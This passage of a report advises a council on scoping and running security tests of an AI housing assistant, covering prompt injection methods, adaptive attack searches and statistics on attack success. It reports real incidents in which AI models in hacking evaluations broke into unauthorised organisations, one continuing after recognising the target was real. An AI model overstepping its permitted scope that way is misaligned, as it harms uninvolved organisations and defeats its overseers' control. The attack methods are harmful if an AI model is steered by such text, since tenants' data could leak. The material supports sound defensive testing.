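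Unlike a contract with a particular firm, a safe harbour is open to people the council has never met. Under their contract, Birch must do ten days' work and keep the results confidential, and the council must pay and provide accounts. A researcher who relies on a safe harbour owes the council no work, so if no reports arrive, the council can't tell whether anyone has looked. Researchers also bear more of the legal risk, because they have to judge for themselves whether the policy covers an action, often without anyone to ask.

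Neither document can waive someone else's rights. A model supplier's safe harbour for its own products doesn't permit anyone to attack the council's case files through the supplier's model. The council can't excuse a breach of the supplier's terms or stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, though a prosecutor would find it hard to show that access was unauthorised if the council had clearly authorised it in advance.

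Informal assurances are weaker still. One researcher told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Industry groups object that a firm can't get insurance or instruct its staff on the basis of such an assurance, and a council shouldn't ask a testing firm to rely on one.

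### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, it emerged that several tests of AI models' hacking ability had reached systems that nobody had authorised them to test. These were capability evaluations, in which a developer measures how well its model can attack, and they didn't involve any customer's application. But testing firms now use AI agents too, and those agents could reach unauthorised systems in the same way.

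On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

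Anthropic had authorised attacks on fictional targets in an environment provided by Irregular, an outside testing firm, but the three organisations had not authorised any attacks. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest incident happened in April, and neither company noticed the connection until Anthropic's review in July.

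In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a company to serve as the target, but a real company's website had the same name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one and broke into it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real and continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

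In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded hostile code to a public registry where programmers download software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude hadn't known existed, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had considered that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because the machines' date was 2026.

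In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise.

Only six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed went wrong, or about one in 23,500. That low rate doesn't help the companies affected, and a single run was enough to produce those 9,000 scans. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's commentary, says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry but do show that the risk is real. Meta has since also admitted to a breach of an outside company, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. ITPro writes that the agents of all three developers "escaped" their tests, but that word describes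 Anthropic's incidents poorly because its models left through a connection that was already open.

In its own defence, Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and notes that its newest model was the one that stopped. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this explanation, although it also warns that three uncontrolled incidents prove little about whether newer models behave better. The first incident fits the explanation least well, because Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the company was real.

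Computer-misuse law fits these cases poorly. Section 1 of the British Act applies to a person who knows that the access is unauthorised, and by Anthropic's account nobody at either company knew at the time what the models were doing. According to Raywood, the Act also covers recklessness about serious damage, but only when the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorised. A company whose systems an agent has broken into might do better with a civil claim.

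### Keeping an AI agent within its permission

Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That may be true, and stating the scope would have taken little effort. But a prompt can't be the only limit, for the same reason that the council can't rely on its system prompt to stop prompt injection. The model may find reasons not to follow the instruction, as Mythos 5 found reasons to dismiss its own correct suspicion.

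If Birch uses an agent, the network should therefore block every connection except those to systems whose owners have agreed to the test. Birch should check this before the test by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's own machine. Anthropic lists this kind of check and live log monitoring among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Any invented company should have a web address from the small set that internet standards reserve for examples, so that the address can't match a real company's. Even a firm with CREST's accreditation for AI-Enabled Penetration Testing should have to show the council how it has set these limits.

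The network rule could still fail, since OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Someone at Birch should watch the agent while it works and be able to stop it immediately. The danger is probably smaller with an ordinary commercial model, because Anthropic ran its evaluations without the safeguards on its public models and says they would have blocked what happened. But Anthropic is judging its own product. The safeguards can also hinder legitimate testing, which gives firms a reason to look for models with fewer of them.

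The housing assistant also needs limits, because it can send email on its own. If a test email succeeds, the assistant will send a real message to whatever address the testers included. On a test copy, the council can have the mail service deliver everything to Birch. On the live system, the council could hold back any reply to an invented tenant unless the address is on a list Birch has supplied.

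The contract should also settle who warns an outside organisation if something goes wrong. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and without the warning they might never have known to change their passwords.

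## How the scope is written

Once everyone concerned has given permission, the council and Birch have to agree in writing what the testers will attack. The NCSC's scoping rules for CHECK are a sensible basis for this, though Birch isn't a CHECK member and doesn't have to follow them. A firm that applied the rules thoughtfully to the housing assistant would ask most of the right questions, but they wouldn't prompt a less thoughtful firm to ask who writes the text that a language model reads.

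### What the scope has to identify

The NCSC requires the firm and the customer to identify the system, the threats and who is behind them, the component technologies and their configuration, and the types of test.

Testers can identify an ordinary service mostly by listing its addresses. MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, the UK housing ministry's guidance for its own staff, asks for IP addresses, web addresses and code repositories. That list would cover the council's dashboard, but it might leave out the system prompt if the digital team keeps it in the model supplier's online console. Japan AISI advises testers to obtain diagrams of the system and the network, and to trace how the model's inputs and outputs connect to everything else. For the housing assistant, the easiest way to do this is to follow one email from arrival to reply and write down every piece of software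 that handles it.

Some of this tracing should happen before anyone signs the scope, although published methods tend to put it later. In OWASP AI Exchange's method, testers define the scope before they study the system. OWASP's draft GenAI Red Teaming Manual puts scoping in the first of eight phases and mapping the points where someone could reach or influence the system in the third, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it. Birch might discover only in the third phase that the repairs calendar copies tenants' text messages into their case files. Text messages would then be a way to reach the model, but they would be out of scope. The council should either pay for half a day of mapping before it signs or agree on a quick way to add a channel later. CHECK firms have to keep their strategy under review during a test and report any changes to its boundaries,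 so a change of scope doesn't necessarily mean the test was badly planned.

The NCSC describes a typical strategy with three kinds of attacker. An external attacker tries to get into the system, an internal one tries to gain extra privileges or evade detection, and a network attacker tries to move on to other machines. A repair contractor who writes a hostile note doesn't fit any of these neatly, because he never tries to log in. The threat list for an AI application therefore has to include everyone who writes text that the application retrieves, and it should state how each person's text arrives and whether anyone reads it before the model does. An officer who scans a relative's letter might notice a strange paragraph, but nobody at the council reads the emails before the model processes them.

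CHECK firms must test each threat in the scope against each major component. Six kinds of attacker and eight components make 48 combinations, and Birch has planned six days for the model and its tools. Many combinations are pointless (a relative's letter, for example, is no use against the dashboard's login page), and the NCSC also tells firms to prioritise the greatest risks. Birch should still list the combinations it drops and explain why, so that the council can object.

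The component list needs the most additions. It should include the model, the system prompt, the retrieval index (the searchable catalogue of case files), the memory, each tool and its permissions, and any filters on inputs or outputs. According to SecurityBrief US, the components in CREST's standard for AI testing also include plugins and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), which are easy to forget because users never see them. If an application uses several models, Japan AISI tells testers to classify each by its function. The council might use one model to read emails and a cheaper one to check replies, and an attacker may have to get past both.

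The NCSC's word "configuration" covers more in an AI application than it does elsewhere. APXML, in teaching material on red-teaming language models, recommends naming the exact model, its version, and whether the test covers the live deployment or a staging copy. The scope should also record settings such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words) and how many documents each search returns, because changing either could make a previously unsuccessful attack succeed.

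*A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) lists a change freeze among the things a written scope should confirm. The council can stop its own staff from editing the system prompt during the test, but it may not be able to stop the supplier updating the model. A sample scope from APXML merely states the assumption that nobody will update the model. It would be better to ask the supplier for a fixed version and to have Birch send the same few emails every morning. One different reply wouldn't prove that the model had changed, because replies vary anyway, but a sudden run of different results would be a reason to ask the supplier whether it had.

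The term "AI red-teaming" is too vague to put in a contract, so the council should name the tests it wants, such as sending hostile text through every channel, calling each tool directly, reviewing permissions, and running a conventional security test of the dashboard and servers. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into evaluating the model, testing the implementation, assessing the infrastructure and analysing behaviour at runtime. The council should spend little on evaluating the model, because it rents the model and can't change it.

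### The scoping meeting

The NCSC requires all the relevant risk owners, who answer for the harm if something goes wrong, to attend the scoping meeting and describe their concerns. Technical staff explain where the organisation's systems begin and end. A team leader from the testing firm then decides which tests would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses, taking into account the components the customer trusts least.

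An AI application may have more risk owners than expected. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government, gives roles to senior responsible owners, policy, ethics and legal advisers, operational and security teams, and engineers who test AI components. The council's meeting can be smaller, but it needs to include the head of housing, the officer responsible for the case files and whoever wrote the system prompt.

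It should also invite a housing officer who works with tenants escaping violence. That officer knows that a tenant's new address can be the most dangerous item in a file, which a network diagram would not show. Japan AISI likewise wants experts in the application's field to help develop the scenarios, and suggests inventing typical users to make it easier to imagine what they would type and how a bad answer would affect them.

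The customer has to provide documents as well as people. The NCSC expects all available security documentation and a recent vulnerability assessment if there is one. For an AI application, Japan AISI adds the system prompts, the limits on how often the application may call the model, and the results of any red-teaming by other organisations. The council should ask its supplier for those results, which could save Birch from repeating attacks the supplier has already tried on the model.

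If a CHECK firm knows that a requested test won't help the customer understand its vulnerabilities, it must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the firm records both its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The NCSC's example is a test at the wrong stage of a project. A test of the housing assistant would be too early if the digital team were still rewriting its system prompt every day. A request for "a jailbreak score" would also be the wrong test, since the council's main worry is a leak of tenants' data. Recording the advice protects the firm and also helps the council, because an auditor who later asks why nobody tested the email route can find out whether the firm overlooked it or the council refused to pay.

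If the customer doesn't want a critical part tested, perhaps because a failure would be too disruptive, the NCSC also requires the firm to assess it by other means, such as comparing its version number with lists of known vulnerabilities. Comparing version numbers works less well for a language model, because no particular update removes its susceptibility to prompt injection. If the council won't allow attacks on the live case-file search, Birch can instead read its permission settings to see whether a search covers every tenancy. Instead of testing the contractor's schedule, Birch could ask how the contractor would handle fifty emergency bookings in an hour.

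The model itself is harder to scope. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that established providers take on securing their own part of the service, which is a good reason for the council not to pay Birch to attack the supplier's servers. But the council can't exclude the model's connection to the case files for the same reason, because the supplier didn't decide to make that connection.

### Choices that limit what a test can find

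Two UK ministries give conflicting advice on whether to test the live system. The Ministry of Justice says a live test gives greater assurance, and allows a copy only for tests that might cause problems. MHCLG tells its teams to use a separate environment. Both say any copy must behave like the original.

A faithful copy of the housing assistant needs the same model version, system prompt, filters and permissions, and a similar amount of material to search. A hostile note might turn up in almost every search if the copy held only twenty invented tenancies, but might never turn up among thousands of real files. A small copy can therefore exaggerate some weaknesses and hide others, so the council should fill it with several thousand invented files, which a language model could write cheaply.

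The council can also reset the copy after an attack, which matters more for AI than for most software. Japan AISI warns that hostile input can degrade a live system that learns from its users, and that testers need to consider how far they can restore it. The assistant's memory raises the same problem. It is probably best to do most of the work on the copy and then repeat the successful attacks on the live system, using only the invented tenancies there. Japan AISI allows testers to choose a different environment for each attack scenario.

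The council must next decide whether the testers may see the system prompt. In black-box testing, they get no inside information, which is closest to an outside attacker's position. In white-box testing, they see the design and can tailor attacks to it. Japan AISI says that only black-box testing is generally possible for a rented commercial model, but the council can still show Birch everything it wrote itself.

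If Birch sees the prompt, it might report attacks that no outsider could devise. But withholding the prompt also makes the test less realistic, because criminals can spend months guessing what Birch would have to guess in six days. Birch could work without the prompt on the first day, which would also show whether an outsider can extract it, and read it on the second. The report should then say which attacks depended on having read the prompt.

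*Planning AI red teaming* recommends testing both before and after protective measures, such as filters, are in place. Birch faces what a criminal would face when the filters are on, and learns what would happen if a criminal found wording they missed when they are off. If an attack works only with the filters off, they are the only protection against it, and the council should know this before it switches to cheaper ones. If the supplier has built protections into the model service that the council can't switch off, the scope should record that they stayed on.

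Alarms are different, because if the council switches them off, it won't learn whether its staff would have noticed the attack. The Ministry of Justice warns that acting on an alert during a test, for instance by blocking the testers' address, can affect the test. The council could leave the alarms on and tell only the head of its security team about the exercise. Birch would have to log the time of every email it sent, so that the head of security could tell the test from a real attack on the same day.

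Each stand-in for a real tool should apply the same permissions as the tool it replaces. A mock mail tool that accepts any address will make a leak seem possible even if the real mail server would have refused to send the message, while a mock that always refuses will hide a real leak. The scope also has to state how much proof Birch needs. Japan AISI distinguishes between pointing out that an attack may be possible, providing evidence that it is likely to succeed, and confirming that it does. For the housing assistant, these might correspond to seeing that the search covers every tenancy, seeing the model request a neighbour's file, and receiving the neighbour's address by email.

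The number of attempts also affects the result, since an attack may work only occasionally. If Birch pursued five goals through three channels and tried each combination twenty times, it would send 300 emails. Over six seven-hour days, that would leave about eight minutes to write each one and read the result. The scope should set the total number of attempts but let the testers shift them from hopeless attacks to promising ones. It should also account for the supplier's usage limits, or Birch might run out of permitted requests halfway through.

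The council's last choice is whether to count a harmful or inaccurate answer as a security finding. Japan AISI says red-teaming must address toxic output, misinformation and fairness as well as security and privacy, though the level required depends on the system. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP's red-teaming guide covers risks to users' safety and trust as well as to the operator's security. The CHECK standard does not clearly settle the question.

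The council should count a bad answer as a security finding if an attacker can cause it to reach someone else, or if it leads to a harmful action. For example, a note in a case file that makes the assistant tell a tenant to ignore a gas leak would count. If a tenant persuades the assistant to insult him, the council may be embarrassed, but Birch shouldn't spend much time on it. The assistant will also give wrong answers when nobody is attacking it. Those could be just as dangerous to the tenant with the gas leak, but finding them takes a large sample of ordinary questions and people who know about housing repairs, so the council should arrange a separate test.

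### A one-page scope for the housing assistant

The page begins with the dates, the names of Birch's testers, the model's version and settings, and a statement that testing takes place on the copy unless a row is marked otherwise. "Invented" tenants are ones the council created for the test.

| Component | Attacker | Goal that counts as success | Method allowed | Exclusion and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
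| Email intake and case-file search | A tenant with a registered address | Birch receives an invented neighbour's new address, in full or in part | Emails with any wording, attachments or hidden text; successful attacks repeated on the live system | Real tenants' files, because the test would itself expose their data |
| Notes and letters in the retrieval index | A repair contractor or a tenant's relative | Planted text changes a reply or booking for another invented tenant | Notes and scanned letters added to invented files | The contractor's own computers, because the contractor hasn't agreed |
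| Memory | A tenant who is about to move out | Text from day one changes what the assistant does on day eight | Emails on day one, with ordinary questions later | Memory on the live system, because nobody can be sure of removing planted text |
| Repairs calendar | A tenant with a grudge | The assistant books or cancels a visit for somebody else | Emails, and direct calls to the calendar tool | The contractor's live schedule, because false emergencies would send out real staff; a stand-in replaces it |
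| Outgoing mailbox | Anyone who can send an email | The assistant writes to an address unconnected with the sender's tenancy | Messages to addresses that Birch controls | All other addresses, because real people would receive the messages |
| System prompt and filters | A stranger with no tenancy | Birch extracts text, or finds a way past a filter, that helps it reach another goal on this page | One day without seeing the prompt, then full access; filters on and off | The supplier's safeguards against subjects such as weapons, because they don't protect tenants' data |
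| Dashboard and servers | A junior officer, or a stranger on the internet | Birch opens a file without permission or takes control of an officer's account | A conventional penetration test by the added specialist | Attacks meant to overload the service, because tenants need to report emergencies |

The goal in the first row includes "in full or in part" because a postcode might be enough for someone to find a former partner. If the goal required the exact address, an assistant that revealed everything except the house number would pass.

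The scope should give a reason for each exclusion so that the council can see what would have to change before a later test could include the excluded part. For example, the contractor might agree next year. Giving reasons also exposes bad ones. If the digital team wanted to exclude the memory because it was "still being improved", the head of housing could reasonably ask why it was already storing notes about tenants.

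At SecureLayer7, a testing vendor, the customer writes the objective, the vendor's staff write the plan of attack, and both sign off before testing starts. This division of labour is sensible because the council knows which outcomes would hurt its tenants, and Birch knows how an attacker might cause them.

### A good result for the wrong part

The council might be tempted to buy a cheaper test. Suppose its website also has a chat box where anyone can ask how to report damp. The chat box uses the same model as the email assistant, but it has no tools and can't search the case files. A firm spends two days sending it 300 jailbreak prompts, none of which works, and reports that "the council's AI housing assistant resisted all 300 attacks".

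The head of housing reads this and concludes that the assistant is safe. But a tenant's email could obtain a neighbour's address, because the email assistant's search covers every tenancy. Testing only the chat box could not have revealed this. Appsecco's *AI red teaming for LLM applications* makes the same distinction between a chat box that answers general questions and a feature that reads tickets, calls tools or creates records. Once a product can reach private data, Appsecco advises testers to check what it can access and do, as well as whether someone can jailbreak the model.

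In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, Devansh complains that some "AI red teams" try a few prompt injections, declare success and collect their fee. He also blames AI developers for scoping tests as if their systems were simple web applications from 2015. He gives no figures for how common these practices are, but testers and developers both have a reason to choose the chat box as the target. It is easy to reach, and testing it takes little preparation and is unlikely to disrupt anything.

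CHECK's reporting rules would help only partly. A CHECK report must identify the machines or address ranges that were in and out of scope and explain any decision to test less than the ideal. But if the chat box and the email assistant ran on the same server, the report could correctly list that server as in scope even if the testers tried only one of them. The scope list for an AI application should include every channel through which text reaches the model and identify the ones the testers used.

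It is fine to test only the chat box if that is all the council can afford this month. The report should then have a title like "Test of the public chat box" and state in its first paragraph that nobody tested the email assistant.

### When the possible inputs are endless

Some people may object that no one can write a proper scope for a system that accepts ordinary language, because an attacker can phrase a request in countless ways, in any language, over several messages or inside a scanned letter. No scope could cover them all, and HiddenLayer, a security vendor, warns that a vague or overly broad scope can make a test less effective.

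The council should define the scope by the outcomes it wants to prevent and the tools an attacker could use to cause them. Conventional testers already work in a similar way. Their scope lists a search box as a target, and they choose what to type into it, so nobody has to list every possible input. The housing assistant has three tools and perhaps a dozen outcomes that would seriously harm someone, which is few enough for a council to discuss in an afternoon.

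UK financial regulators have worked this way since 2014 under CBEST, a scheme that tests financial firms with simulated attacks. A bank starts with its most important business services. It then carries out an impact assessment to identify the systems behind those services and the "compromise actions" that testers will attempt, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The bank can do this without predicting every email an attacker might send to its staff.

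The Bank also reports that CBEST has shown the value of simulating highly privileged insiders, since this tests the controls inside a network rather than those at its edge. Birch could do the same by starting with direct access to the model's tools, the worst case that David C of the NCSC tells designers to assume. It would call the case-file search as the assistant would when answering one invented tenant, but request another tenant's file. If the search software blocks every such request, Birch needn't spend attempts on emails that ask for another tenant's file. If the software allows it, a leak is possible, and Birch can use its remaining attempts to find out how easily an email causes one.

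This approach still misses harms that nobody thought to forbid. The assistant might never reveal an address but answer "I can't discuss that tenancy" about an occupied flat and "I can't find that tenancy" about an empty one. A burglar could use the difference to find empty flats. Other harms consist entirely of permitted actions. If a hundred tenants each booked a genuine-looking repair, or one person booked them all through the tenants' email accounts, the bookings could fill the calendar for a month without any of them meeting the goal in the calendar row.

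A team with a fixed goal may also stop at the first route it finds. If Birch gets the neighbour's address through an email on day two, it has met the goal, but a contractor's note might work just as well. The scope should require Birch to try every listed channel even after one succeeds.

The council could set aside one of the six days for Birch to look for harms nobody has predicted, using any attack it chooses, any invented tenant and any tool on the copy. The testers should spend part of that day with the housing officers, who have already seen how people misuse the repairs service and may think of something the written scope leaves out.

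## How attacks are run and success is measured

Now that the scope is signed, Birch can start sending hostile emails to the council's copy of the housing assistant. Most will fail, and the council has to decide how much that should reassure it. In a conventional test, one failed attack can be enough to show that a defence works against it, since a parameterised query that stops an attack on a search box today will stop the same attack tomorrow. But language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an email that fails on Monday may work on Tuesday even if nobody has changed anything.

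### What a run of failures can show

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that no attempt affects the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

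Testers usually face the opposite problem. They know that n attempts failed, and they want to know how high p could still be. By convention, they look for the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is the highest success rate that the results leave plausible, not an estimate of p, which may be far lower. After one failed attempt the bound is 95%, so a single failure rules out almost nothing. After 20 failures it is about 14%. If Birch used all 300 of its allotted emails on one goal and none worked, the bound would be about 1%. Getting it below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 failures.

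Real attacks don't fit the assumptions exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With a constant p of 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The actual rates are probably lower because 4.7% is an average across easy targets, which can be compromised within a few attempts, and hard ones, which resist nearly every attack.

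The formula can overstate the value of persistence for an attacker who repeats the same attack, and understate it for one who learns from each failure, because that attacker's p rises over successive attempts.

### GOV.UK Chat's 508 blocked attempts

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the UK government chatbot's safety guardrails prevented all 508 jailbreak attempts during two public pilots. This result shows how the bound works on real data, but someone could easily read too much into it.

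With 508 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.59% per attempt. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would include about six successes on average, with a 99.7% chance of at least one. The pilots had about 10,800 users, so about 21,000 people behaving the same way would make 1,000 attempts, and the Government Digital Service plans to offer the chatbot to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app.

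The true rate could be much lower than 0.59%. But the data don't really support even this bound, which holds only if the 508 attempts were comparable and made on one system, and every success was counted.

The attempts came from pilot users, who were there to ask about tax, benefits and visas. Some may have known a good deal about jailbreaking, but many probably tried once and gave up. Their failures tell us little about what an expert could do in a week. In November 2024, as the first pilot began, DSIT acknowledged that the chatbot's developers had already encountered jailbreaks during internal testing. This suggests that people who know a system well can succeed where casual users fail, although the developers then strengthened the guardrails, so an expert may not have been able to break the later version.

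The attempts also span two versions of the product. The first pilot tested a website, and the second tested a chatbot inside the app after significant changes. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes improvements to how the software sorts questions. Only about a tenth of the pilots' questions came from the app. If jailbreak attempts were split the same way, the later version received about 51 of them, and the bound for that version is nearly 6%.

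The Government Digital Service doesn't explain how it identified the 508 jailbreak attempts. If its guardrails or monitoring flagged them, any jailbreak that went undetected would be missing from both the attempts and the successes. Staff reviewed 1,084 questions and answers from the first pilot and might have noticed a common failure. But they could easily have missed a rare one, because they reviewed under 5% of the questions users asked.

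The 508 attempts are therefore decent evidence that casual mischief rarely gets past the guardrails. The chatbot's IT Health Check and its assessment by the AI Security Institute provide better evidence about determined attackers, because the testers were trying to break in.

### The order of the work

Birch's testers begin by checking their map of the application against what it does. They can do this harmlessly by putting a small instruction into each channel, such as a contractor's note asking for the word "heron" at the end of any reply about that tenancy. If the word appears in a reply, text from that channel reaches the model and can influence it. If it doesn't, the note may not have reached the model, or the model may not have followed it. The testers need the log of the model's input to find out which.

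Testers try known attacks next, because these take little effort and a tool can send hundreds of them overnight. Some work on almost any application. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorted 1,433 winning attacks from a competition that the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Essentially the same trick got a fake executive approval past an expenses assistant and multiplied an industrial order by fifty. This is the organiser's own account, but it suggests that a forged approval from a housing manager is worth trying early.

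A few attacks in the library that have beaten a resistant model are more useful to Birch than hundreds that have only fooled a weak one. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took attacks that had worked on one model in a public competition and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5.

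The testers then adapt to whatever stopped them. If a filter caught the email before the model read it, they can try wording that looks more like ordinary correspondence. If the model read the email and declined, they can make the request look like part of its job. If the search software denied access to the file, they should move on. Access to the logs is valuable because an outsider sees the same polite reply about a boiler in all three cases.

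When testers manage to manipulate the model, they follow the attack through to its consequence. Suppose an email makes the model request a neighbour's file, but the model leaves the neighbour's address out of its reply. The attack has not succeeded yet, but the hardest part may be over. The testers can look for another way to get the address out, such as a calendar entry that the sender is allowed to see. They should also read the tool logs and the mail server's records, since the reply can look harmless even when the assistant has done something else. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, an attack generally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times.

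Finally, the testers repeat the attacks that worked and log everything. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, though at least half worked again on the more resistant models. A single success may be enough to cause harm if it leaks someone's address. But the council can't tell whether an attack worked by chance or works reliably until Birch has tried it again with the memory cleared.

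The log should hold the exact text, the channel, the time, the model's version and settings, the filters in use, every tool call and the outcome. It has to include failed attacks, because nobody can calculate a success rate without them.

### Old attacks and new ones

There is unusually strong evidence that testing only known attacks isn't enough. Stopping there would be cheaper, since a fixed set of test prompts takes little skill to run, and testers could repeat the same test every month.

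In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes an experiment on agent hijacking, CAISI's name for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. The experiment used the AgentDojo benchmark, which has office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The tested agent, built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted the benchmark's existing attacks fairly well, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time.

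CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so that they couldn't tailor an attack to the tasks used for scoring. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, which they weren't designed for.

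The model was the same throughout. A buyer who had seen only the 11% result would have badly underestimated what a few skilled people could do to it.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely by task. The agent often downloaded and ran a hostile program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It was much less likely to complete a long sequence of stealing files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. An average for the housing assistant would be just as unhelpful if it combined revealing an address with adding a rude word to a reply.

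*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attacks, which were adjusted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. An automated search for better attack wording raised this to 96%. Against Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking outside text, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

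In the search, one language model proposes some wording, the system under attack responds, and a second model scores how close the attempt came to succeeding. The first model then revises the most promising attempts, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 queries in all. In some tests, the first model also received the targeted filter's confidence score. A disgruntled tenant would have none of these resources, so the 96% describes what a well-equipped attacker could do. Success also depended heavily on the model under attack. With Spotlighting in place, the search succeeded in 99% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% against GPT-5 Mini.

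GPT-5 Mini is also the clearest example of how fixed tests can overstate security. With no added defence, it resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks in the sample, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which set an agent's actions before it reads outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. This supports the case for limiting what a manipulated model can do. Nearly all of the 12 defences they tested depend on a model, either the agent itself or a filter, detecting the attack.

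### What people find that fixed tests miss

A fixed set of prompts contains attacks written for a different system. Developers may have trained their model on these or similar attacks, in which case a good score mainly shows that the training worked. If a filter blocks a phrase, the test tool also just sends the next prompt on its list, whereas a person would reword the blocked one.

A fixed set of attacks also contains nothing specific to the organisation. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected read like routine office procedure, with the harmful step presented as a requirement that had to come first and no obvious demand to ignore earlier instructions. A filter strict enough to catch such text would also block many genuine emails. Someone who had spent a morning with the council's housing officers could write a far more convincing version than any in a public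 library of attacks.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants to compare people with software. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favors the human testers because it sets a crowd against a single run of one program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. Birch is sending two people, so these results are a better guide to its prospects than the crowd's perfect record. They suggest that a small team should run an automated search overnight and spend its days on attacks that require knowledge of the council.

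Birch's plan of 20 attempts for each combination of goal and channel may also be too small. The search typically needed 13 queries before its first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. Twenty attempts would probably expose a weak model but could miss a weakness in a strong one.

Fixed tests are still useful because they allow a fair comparison between two models and can show within an hour that a change to the system prompt has made the assistant worse.

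### What competitions have measured

Public competitions gather many more adaptive attacks than a hired team could write. The US body CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such competitions give a better idea of how models and defences will stand up to real adversaries, who keep changing their methods.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built with 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

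The most important finding for the housing assistant is that indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones, at an average of 27.1% compared with 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The settings for the two kinds of attack may have differed in difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that an assistant that reads strangers' emails is harder to defend than a chatbot that responds only to its user.

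Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per forbidden behaviour, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so the result shows what an attacker with a good library of attacks can do, while a beginner would take longer.

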